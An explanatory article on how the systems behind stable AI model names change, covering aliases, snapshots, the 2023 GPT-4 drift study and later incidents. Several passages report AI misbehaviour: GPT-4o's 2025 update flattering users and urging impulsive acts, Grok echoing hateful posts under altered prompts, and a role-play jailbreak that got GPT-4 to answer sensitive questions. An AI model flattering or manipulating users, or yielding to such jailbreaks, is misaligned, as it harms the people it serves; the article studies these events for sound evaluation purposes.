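# Model version drift behind stable API names, and how to verify which AI model was tested

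## What does a model name identify?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Most people who use the strongest models never have a copy of one. The developer keeps the files on its own or a cloud company's machines and answers requests over the internet. Customers name a model in each request, and that name is usually all they know about the system that answers.

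Test results are reported under the same names. A developer publishes a score for a named model, a regulator reads it, and a researcher tries to reproduce it months later. Often the name no longer refers to the system that earned the score, though all three assume it does. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to this problem in 2023 with a study of GPT-4. Following a single request shows how the system behind a name can change while the name stays the same.

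### From a name to an answer

A model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and the developer periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint. The developer then puts one of these checkpoints into service.

Suppose a program asks for `gpt-5.6`, an OpenAI model name. It sends the request to an endpoint, which here means an address where a provider answers requests under a given model name. (OpenAI also uses "endpoint" for the routes into its service, such as `v1/responses`, each of which can reach many models.) The request contains the model name, the question and a few settings, such as how much effort the model should spend on reasoning. OpenAI's software then looks up the name. `gpt-5.6` is an alias, a name that the provider may redirect to a newer version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*,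 a dated list of changes to its service for programmers (the API), `gpt-5.6` led to `gpt-5.6-sol` when OpenAI released the model family in July 2026.

The provider may put its own instructions, the system prompt, before the user's question. It may also add documents it has retrieved and run a classifier that looks for misuse. A router sends the request to a machine that has the weights loaded. That machine computes a probability for every token that could come next, the sampling software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A filter may check the text before it is returned. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, count all these parts, along with the hardware and the serving code, as belonging to the configuration that a test measures. Together they make up the served configuration. An outsider sees only the answers,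 any labels the provider attaches to them, and the public documentation.

The alternative to an alias is a snapshot, a version of the model that the provider promises not to change. Each snapshot has its own identifier, often including a date, and calling it by that exact identifier is known as pinning. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for its flagship model of September 2026, says customers can use snapshots to "lock in a specific version of the model".

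The spelling of a model name does not show whether the name is an alias or a snapshot. `gpt-6-astra` has no date, yet it is the only entry on that model's list of snapshots and aliases. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed its naming convention partway through the series. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a snapshot, but moved it to newer models on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026.

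"Snapshot" can also mean a state saved during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's report on its pre-release tests, uses the word for states saved at various points in training. Calling those states "checkpoints" and keeping "snapshot" for a released version avoids confusion, since a developer can test several checkpoints and release only one.

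### Where a change can enter

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the changes that providers make after release into model, system and surface layers. In their view, governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, although many changes happen in the other two.

A change in the model layer, such as further training or quantization, alters the weights. Quantization stores them at lower precision to cut costs. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the shift to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and rolled the update back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the label remained GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

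The system layer is the software around the weights: system prompts, classifiers, document retrieval, tools and routing. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. The bug was apparently in the software that prepares pictures for the model, and OpenAI kept both model names after the fix. It advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Image test scores from before the fix describe a system that is no longer available.

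Surface-layer changes concern the product through which a person reaches the model. The same model can behave differently in a chatbot and through the API. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat site, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. A refusal test run through the API without those instructions would have measured different behavior. The layers overlap here because a system prompt belongs to the system layer but also helps distinguish one surface from another.

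A developer can announce any of these changes, as OpenAI did when it published the image fix with a date and the names of the affected models. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour or in the system that no disclosure links to a named version and an effective date. The old score no longer applies after either kind of change, but if the change was announced, a checker (any outside party that repeats or verifies a developer's test) at least knows this.

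### One name, several systems, and the reverse

One alias can refer to a series of different models over time. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months of the model behind `deepseek-chat`, a name the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept throughout. In May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API but kept the model's name.

A model name can also cover several configurations at the same time. Microsoft's Azure cloud sells access to OpenAI's GPT-5 models with a content filter on by default, but Abraham and Bucknall found no such default in OpenAI's own service. They also give an example from open-weight models, which anyone may download and host. The hosting company Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's `gpt-oss-120b` in MXFP4, a four-bit number format. Groq, another host, offers the same weights without disclosing the precision,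 so a customer can't tell from the name whether both hosts use the same number format.

Two names can also refer to the same model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 together on 1 September 2026. Its announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, calls them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". The system card more precisely describes two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. By November, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1.

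Scores differ between the two names. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran Fable with its production safeguards on and thinks they probably lowered its results. It reports no margin of error for this test, so some of the five-point gap may be noise. When the safeguards intervened during Anthropic's benchmark runs, an older model usually finished the task (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Claude Opus 5 for biology). On one computer-use test, an intervention counted as zero. A score under the name "Fable 5.1" can therefore include work done by other models, so this single release has both two names for one model and one name for several models.

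Cloud companies add more names for the same model. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's page on Amazon's Bedrock service, lists a base identifier, `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1`, and variants with the prefixes `us.` and `global.`. These strings tell the service where to send a request and were never meant to certify which model answers it.

### References that hold and references that move

Programmers have long had tools for this problem. Git, the program most of them use to track versions of their files, gives every saved version, or commit, a hash, which is a short value computed from the content. Changing one character changes the hash, so a commit hash cannot come to refer to something else without anyone noticing. A branch name such as `master` is, according to Git's manual, a "lightweight movable pointer". Each new commit moves it, so two people who use the name a month apart will usually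 get different files. Git also has tags, which mark releases and are supposed to stay fixed, but a person with the right permissions can move or delete them.

A model alias behaves like a Git branch, because the provider can point it to a new version. A snapshot is closest to a Git tag, because it stays fixed only if the provider keeps its promise not to change it. Hosted models seldom come with an equivalent of Git's commit hash, which is computed from the content and so changes whenever the content does.

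Ristea and Mavroudis define a *resolution* *r* as any procedure that takes an identifier *i* to one specific configuration, *r(i)*, or to nothing if the identifier no longer works. The identifier has *referential stability* over a context *C* if every use of it within *C* leads to the same configuration. The context can be a period of time, a country, a group of users, or some mixture, so stability is a matter of degree. OpenAI's record shows no change to `chat-latest` between 24 June and 6 August 2026, so the name may have been stable for a test that began and ended in July, but it was certainly not stable over the year.

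Under this definition, a name is not stable if it leads to "more than one materially different configuration", so someone has to decide which differences are material. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster to run and stated that the weights had not changed. That is probably the same system for a test of factual knowledge, but it may not be for a test with a time limit. If every hardware change counts, hardly any hosted name is ever stable, and if only the weights count, a new safety filter would be missed. The sensible reading is that a component matters if it could affect the behaviour that the claim is about. Ristea and Mavroudis take roughly this view when they include any component that may "materially affect the evaluated behavior". The checker therefore has to judge which components matter before measuring anything.

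A claim about a model has two parts. The substantive part is that somebody tested some configuration and it had a certain property. The referential part is that people who use the name later will reach that configuration. A claim is *bound* if the name identifies a configuration and is stable over the context in which people mean to use the claim. Otherwise it is *unbound*. An unbound claim may be true of the system that the developer tested, but it gives nobody a reliable way to reach that system. A bound claim can still be false if, for example, the developer tested a fixed snapshot carelessly.

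Citing a dated snapshot helps tie a claim to a particular model, though the snapshot may not fix the whole configuration. Anthropic keeps the weights of a given model identifier fixed, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour.

### 62% in March, 54% in July

Suppose a developer reports in March that its model scored 62% on a test. In July, a checker sends the same test to the same model name and gets 54%. Why are the scores different?

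The weights may differ because the provider moved an alias to a newer version, trained the model further, or quantized it. Or they may differ because the developer's March test used a checkpoint that was never released, in which case the released model may not have changed between March and July.

Alternatively, the weights may be the same but the software around them may have changed. A stricter classifier may now block some of the questions, or a new system prompt may make the answers more cautious. Fable and Mythos have identical weights but scored five points apart on one test, which suggests how large an effect to expect.

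The checker may also have run the test differently. Wording, number of attempts, and the harness (the program that feeds tasks to the model and lets it use tools) can all change a score. Default settings are easy to overlook. Anthropic set Fable 5.1 to high effort by default in Claude Code, its programming tool, and to medium on claude.ai. OpenAI turned reasoning off by default in GPT-5.1, whereas GPT-5 had defaulted to medium. The test itself can also change. The task files of OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, changed in August 2026, and Anthropic warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with earlier published ones.

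Finally, two scores can differ by chance. If a test has *n* questions and a model gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error of the score is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 questions, that is roughly five points for each score and seven points for the difference between them, so two runs of an unchanged system would differ by eight points or more about one time in four. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points, and chance alone would produce such a gap about three times in ten thousand. These figures treat the two runs as independent samples of questions. If both parties used the same questions, the noise is usually smaller because the questions' difficulty largely cancels out. Published tests are often nearer the small end. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Its own run of Claude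 Fable 5 scored 24.7%, compared with 21.4% on the public leaderboard, and it attributes the difference to noise.

Version drift is a change in either the model's weights or the surrounding software. Test settings and chance can produce the gap with nothing changed on the provider's side, so the checker has to rule them out. Abraham and Bucknall note that a temperature of zero or a fixed seed can reduce the variation within one snapshot, but gives no assurance that the same snapshot is still in use.

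If the name had been stable, the failed repetition would have meant that either the March claim was wrong or the two parties measured differently. Without a stable name, Ristea and Mavroudis argue, the checker cannot distinguish these explanations from a third, that the system changed. The developer can reply that the July system is not the March system, and the checker cannot disprove this from the name alone.

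## What did the 2023 study of GPT-4 show?

By July 2023, many regular users of GPT-4 were convinced that it had got worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied having degraded it, and the argument rested mostly on people's impressions of their own chats. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes the headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. In a later version of the study, which added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Both pairs of figures are correct, but neither shows that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

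### Two snapshots and an alias that moved

Chen and colleagues compared March and June versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both GPT-4 versions through its API under separate identifiers, `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0613`. The researchers therefore compared snapshots that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, and did not detect a model changing behind a fixed identifier.

The study matters for model names because the alias `gpt-4` moved from the March snapshot to the June one. OpenAI announced on 13 June, in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), that programs calling `gpt-4` would switch to the new version on 27 June. It referred to `gpt-4` and two similar aliases as "the stable model names". A program written in April to call `gpt-4` would have used the March model until the switch and the June model afterwards, with no change to its code. Pinning `gpt-4-0314`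 would have kept the program on the March model. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the change that a user of the alias would have experienced around 27 June.

OpenAI gave a version and a date for this update, so it was not silent in Abraham and Bucknall's sense, but OpenAI gave much less information about behaviour. It described `gpt-4-0613` as "an updated and improved model with function calling", which meant the model could produce structured requests for other software to carry out. It did not warn of shorter answers or more refusals. Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but thought the lack of release notes might be the most important issue.

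Chen and colleagues put the same questions to both snapshots with the same settings, so differences in method are unlikely to explain the results. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1, which makes a model choose its most probable next token nearly every time. To measure the remaining randomness, they ran an opinion survey twice on each snapshot of GPT-3.5. Between runs, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

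### The missing steps

The revised study has eight tasks. On visual puzzles, both models gained about two percentage points. GPT-4's results on the other seven were:

| Task and measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers, correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey, answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
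| Programming problems, code accepted as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-hop questions, exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

For the prime task, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers (whole numbers divisible by a smaller whole number other than 1). Each prompt asked whether a number, such as 17077, is prime, and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. With 1,000 questions, chance cannot explain a fall of 33 points.

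The length of GPT-4's answers is a better clue. The average fell from 638.3 characters in March to 3.9 in June, which is only enough for a bare "[No]". The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, often helps because the model can build on the text it has already written.

The researchers also asked the same questions without the instruction to measure its effect. March GPT-4 scored 59.6% without it and 84.0% with it, a gain of 24.4 points. June GPT-4 scored 51.0% without it and 51.1% with it. The two versions were only 8.6 points apart without the instruction, so about three-quarters of the fall came from the June model's failure to act on that one sentence in the prompt.

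The second mathematical task showed the same pattern more starkly. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers there were in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 leads to 1. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average answer shrank from 2,163.5 characters to 10.0. Without the step-by-step instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March version, at 32.0% against 27.0%. June GPT-4 answered "1" about three-quarters of the time. Always answering "1" would have scored about a third, so the model very probably wasn't counting.

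GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on primes and from 30.6% to 48.2% on happy numbers. The March version tended to write "[No]" first and reason afterwards, sometimes concluding that the number was prime after all. The researchers scored the initial "[No]", so they marked those responses wrong. The June version reasoned before answering, so part of GPT-3.5's improvement on primes may come from this change in order.

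### Refusals, code and formats

The sensitive questions were 100 requests that a model is not supposed to answer directly, and the researchers labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June. The researchers also tried a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, which asked the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. With it, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. The March figure would have overstated the risk to anyone who used the alias in July. GPT-3.5 barely improved against the jailbreak, answering 100% in March and 96% in June. Without the jailbreak, it answered 2 questions in March and 8 in June, a difference that could easily be chance.

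GPT-4's refusals also became shorter, typically going from a paragraph of reasons in March to a single sentence of apology in June. On the 1,506-question opinion survey, it answered nearly all the questions in March but declined more than three-quarters in June, on the grounds that it had no personal opinions. Anyone using the survey to study the political leanings of "GPT-4" would have had far less data after the alias moved to the June version.

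Chen and colleagues tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. They asked for code only and submitted each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March version's replies but only 10% of the June version's. The June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks, which a chat window would display neatly but the judge could not run. When the researchers removed everything except the code, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%. The June version apparently wrote better code, though the difference is only nine solutions. It was much worse for anyone whose software fed the replies directly into another program.

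GPT-4's score on multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine facts from several documents, rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, while GPT-3.5's fell by almost nine points. A format problem lowered GPT-4's March score. The researchers used a ready-made program from LangChain, a software library, that let the model search Wikipedia and required its replies to be in a fixed format. March GPT-4 often failed to use that format. In one example, it found the right answer, but the program returned an error message because it could not read the reply.

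On the medical exam, the models' overall accuracy changed much less than their individual answers did. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, while 27.9% of its answers changed. Someone who compared only the two scores would have concluded that GPT-3.5 was practically the same model.

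Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and that this caused many of these shifts. They tested this with instructions that required little knowledge or reasoning. When they asked for a yes or no inside square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version did use the brackets, but it capitalised the first letter of the answer, which the researchers counted as a failure. Strict marking is a less likely explanation for other results. When they told GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", compliance fell from 74% in March to 19% in June. The two versions scored within four points of each other on three simple editing instructions given one at a time, but the June version did 24 points worse when the researchers combined removing quotation marks with adding a comma to each word.

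The evidence suggests that the two versions of GPT-4 obeyed different instructions. It does not show a general decline in instruction following, since the March version was the one that failed LangChain's format.

### Why the original figures were 97.6% and 2.4%

In the original version of the study, all 500 numbers in the prime task were prime. Without doing any mathematics, a model would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "composite". On the revised test, which had equal numbers of primes and composites, either strategy would score 50%.

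June GPT-4 was very close to a model that always says "composite". It gave that answer for 987 of the 1,000 numbers in the revised test. It got 12 of the 500 primes right (2.4%) and 499 of the 500 composites (99.8%). March GPT-4 got 488 primes (97.6%) and 352 composites (70.4%). The score on any mixture follows from these rates. If a share *q* of the numbers are prime, the expected accuracy is

*q* × (accuracy on primes) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy on composites).

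With *q* = 1 this gives the original figures, and with *q* = ½ the revised ones. There is no special reason to choose either value. About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, and with that share the order of the two versions reverses:

| Numbers in the test | March GPT-4 | June GPT-4 | Always "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only primes (original version) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
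| Half primes, half composites (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 50% |
| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 (calculated) | about 73% | about 89% | about 89% |

The last row would have supported a headline that GPT-4 had greatly improved at recognising primes, which would have been just as misleading. It is more useful to compare how much each version's answer depended on the number in the question. March GPT-4 classified 97.6% of the primes and about 30% of the composites as prime, so its answer was informative. For June GPT-4, those figures were 2.4% and 0.2%, so its answer carried almost no information about whether the number was prime.

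The researchers kept the balanced test. *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a shorter version by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that covers only mathematics and code, gives 84% and 51%. Price (2024) announced in *Journal Article* that the study had been published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

### Had GPT-4 lost an ability?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the original test was prime. They mainly objected that readers had confused capability with behaviour. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt. Behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt, and a model may have a capability without displaying it.

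Narayanan and Kapoor tied the distinction between capability and behaviour to the way developers train models. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the first stage, which developers don't repeat. It takes months for the largest models. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, shapes how the model responds and can bring out or suppress a capability. Developers do it regularly, so a model's capabilities should stay largely the same between updates while its behaviour varies a great deal. This account fits OpenAI's announcement, which described the June models as fine-tuned for function calling. But the account is an expectation about how updates work, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not measure GPT-4's capabilities in general.

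Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers in the same range as the study's primes. Each was the product of two primes, and they excluded any with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't take a shortcut such as looking at the last digit. March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and were "equally awful".

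That seems to contradict the revised study, in which March GPT-4 got 70.4% of the composites right. The results probably differ because the two tests used different kinds of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from those between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of these end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit alone shows they aren't prime. Only about 5% have no prime factor below 30, so the revised test should have contained roughly 25 numbers of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor used.

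A crude rule would be to call a number composite if it ends in an even digit or a 5, and prime otherwise. This rule gets every prime and about 67% of the composites right, for a score of about 84% on the balanced test. The March version of GPT-4 scored 84.0%. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 was using the last digit, but the rule is enough to reach that score. Chen and colleagues published the models' responses, so anyone could check by sorting the March version's errors by each number's smallest factor.

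Chen and colleagues present March GPT-4's answer on 19997 as an example of correct reasoning steps. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the same answer as evidence of pretence, because the model listed the primes it needed to try and then stated that none of them divided 19997, without showing a single division. It did show divisions in other answers. For 3529, it wrote out a decimal quotient for each divisor. For 4323, it correctly calculated that dividing by 3 gives 1441 and dividing by 11 gives 393, but then claimed that both divisions left a remainder and called the number prime. This error would be expected if the answer "prime" was fixed before the working, but an ordinary slip would look the same.

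The happy-numbers task is stronger evidence that the March version of GPT-4 could calculate. Giving the same answer every time would have scored about a third, but the March version scored 83.6%, so it must have been calculating in most cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's finding about guessing does not extend to this task, because they were criticising the original study, which did not include it.

The happy-number result does not show that the June version of GPT-4 had lost the capability. The June version wrote no steps when it failed, and the March version scored only 27.0% when it wasn't asked for steps. A fair test would have needed a prompt that got the June version to write out its working, and neither team reports finding one. Chen and colleagues showed that the two versions behaved very differently under identical prompts, by margins that chance cannot explain. Narayanan and Kapoor showed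 that the prime result was not evidence of lost mathematical ability. They also report that Zaharia confirmed he and his co-authors were not alleging deliberate degradation. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

The cause of the change is unknown outside OpenAI. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that the fine-tuning data might have contained fewer primes after March, which would have changed the model's default answer. OpenAI declined to comment on the study to the magazine. In a note of 20 July, OpenAI conceded that a new version could be worse at some tasks even when most measurements had improved, and gave this as its reason for letting customers pin a version.

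Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can harm people who build on a model as much as a loss of capability, because prompts that used to work stop working. A checker needs to treat the two differently. If a developer claims that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, that is a claim about behaviour, and it may stop being true as soon as the alias points to a different version. A low score on the original prompt is not enough to refute a claim about capability, such as that a model can count happy numbers, and the checker has to try other prompts first.

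## What has changed behind unchanged names since 2023, and why?

In 2023, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before moving the alias `gpt-4` to a new version. Customers have often had less warning since then. Providers have retrained models, pointed old names at new models, edited system prompts, introduced bugs into serving software and changed the default settings of their products. The model name stayed the same in all the cases below, and in some the provider did not know at first that anything had changed.

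### Retraining

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April 2025 update led GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write responses to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

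The update reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again. A test run half on Saturday and half on Monday would have mixed at least two of these.

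OpenAI's pre-release checks had not caught the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. An outside checker who repeated OpenAI's tests would probably have missed the problem too.

OpenAI did not proactively announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching the model in May 2024, so the name had already referred to a series of models. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

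### Redirected names

A provider can also point an existing name to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall's count of ten releases behind `deepseek-chat` ends in December 2025. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists an eleventh on 24 April 2026, when DeepSeek pointed the name to the non-thinking mode of `deepseek-v4-flash`, which answers without first writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek planned to discontinue `deepseek-chat` three months later.

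Some of these models were behind the name only briefly, such as DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which was there from 22 to 29 September 2025. Successive models could also differ greatly. The update of 24 March 2025 raised DeepSeek's reported score for `deepseek-chat` on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4.

Even an API name that includes a version number can be redirected to a different model. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind `deepseek-v4-flash` with one that had the same architecture and size but had gone through the later stages of training again. The announcement called the new model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 but told customers to keep using `deepseek-v4-flash`. On 10 September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and redirected the name to a different model, V4.1 Flash. According to DeepSeek's *Your First API Call*, the service still accepts the old name, so a program that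 requests V4 Flash gets answers from V4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek updated the model behind `deepseek-v4-pro` on 13 August and the one behind `deepseek-flash`, the name it now recommends, on 17 October. That makes four replacements behind existing names in about eleven weeks. The reported score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 31.2 in September to 42.3 after the October update. DeepSeek named its test harness only for the October figure, so a different harness could account for part of the gain.

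DeepSeek published a version and a date for each of these updates, so anyone reading the log can work out which model was behind a name on a given day. But the log mostly reports capability scores and new features, and gives no refusal rates. A reader can tell from it that a safety result is out of date, but not whether the new model is safer or more dangerous.

### System prompts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed its behaviour abruptly three times in 2025. xAI blamed its instructions each time.

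In February, users of the social network X found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI let users read the prompt. Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says only that the block was brief.

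On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody made what xAI called an unauthorised modification to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Gizmodo reported that the bot then answered innocuous questions with material about "white genocide" in South Africa. The change was obvious to users and seems to have lasted several hours. xAI published its explanation the following night and, according to The Decoder (2025), also put Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

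Less than two months later, outdated instructions got back into the prompt by another route. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other code that the bot depended on restored them at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the replies the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

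xAI looked for the cause by changing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. It concluded that three lines had together led the bot to echo hateful posts. They told it not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If that diagnosis is right, someone who tested the model without those instructions might have found nothing unusual. A published prompt is useful to a checker only if it matches the text the software sends to the model.

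### Serving faults

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic opened an investigation at the end of the month and found three bugs, which it explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first bug appeared on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on its own service on 16 September.

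The second bug came from a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers. From 25 August, it sometimes made models produce tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug was in the sampling software, which draws each of Claude's tokens at random from the most probable candidates. Some steps handled the probabilities at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could produce different most probable tokens, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic's engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens,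 which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault depended on unrelated factors such as which operations ran before or after it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic confirmed the sampling bug in Haiku 3.5 and removed the faulty code from that model on 4 September. After complaints consistent with the same bug, it removed the code from Opus 3 on 12 September. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, only after that second removal.

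Anthropic gives the share of affected requests only for the routing bug. At 0.8%, the bug would have been easy to miss, because only about eight requests in a 1,000-question test would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if Claude had got all eight wrong as a result, the score would have fallen by less than one point, which is within the standard error of about 1.5 points for a score around 60%. At 16%, the effect could have been much larger.

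Users' exposure also varied widely around these averages. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was far rarer for customers who reached the same model through Amazon or Google, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's. Two people running the same test on the same afternoon could therefore have got different scores.

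Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company denies that it ever reduces quality because of demand or server load. It did not know about the bugs for most of August, so a rule requiring providers to announce changes would not have helped.

### Product settings

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained of worse answers again. This time Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates them as follows:

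| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. A dialog box announced the change. Users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. Many of those who complained thought the model had become less intelligent.

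The second change was supposed to save money by having Claude Code delete the model's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly had no record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and use tools oddly. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

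The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The others apparently did not show a comparable loss, so the 3% figure is weak evidence of a drop in Claude's overall performance.

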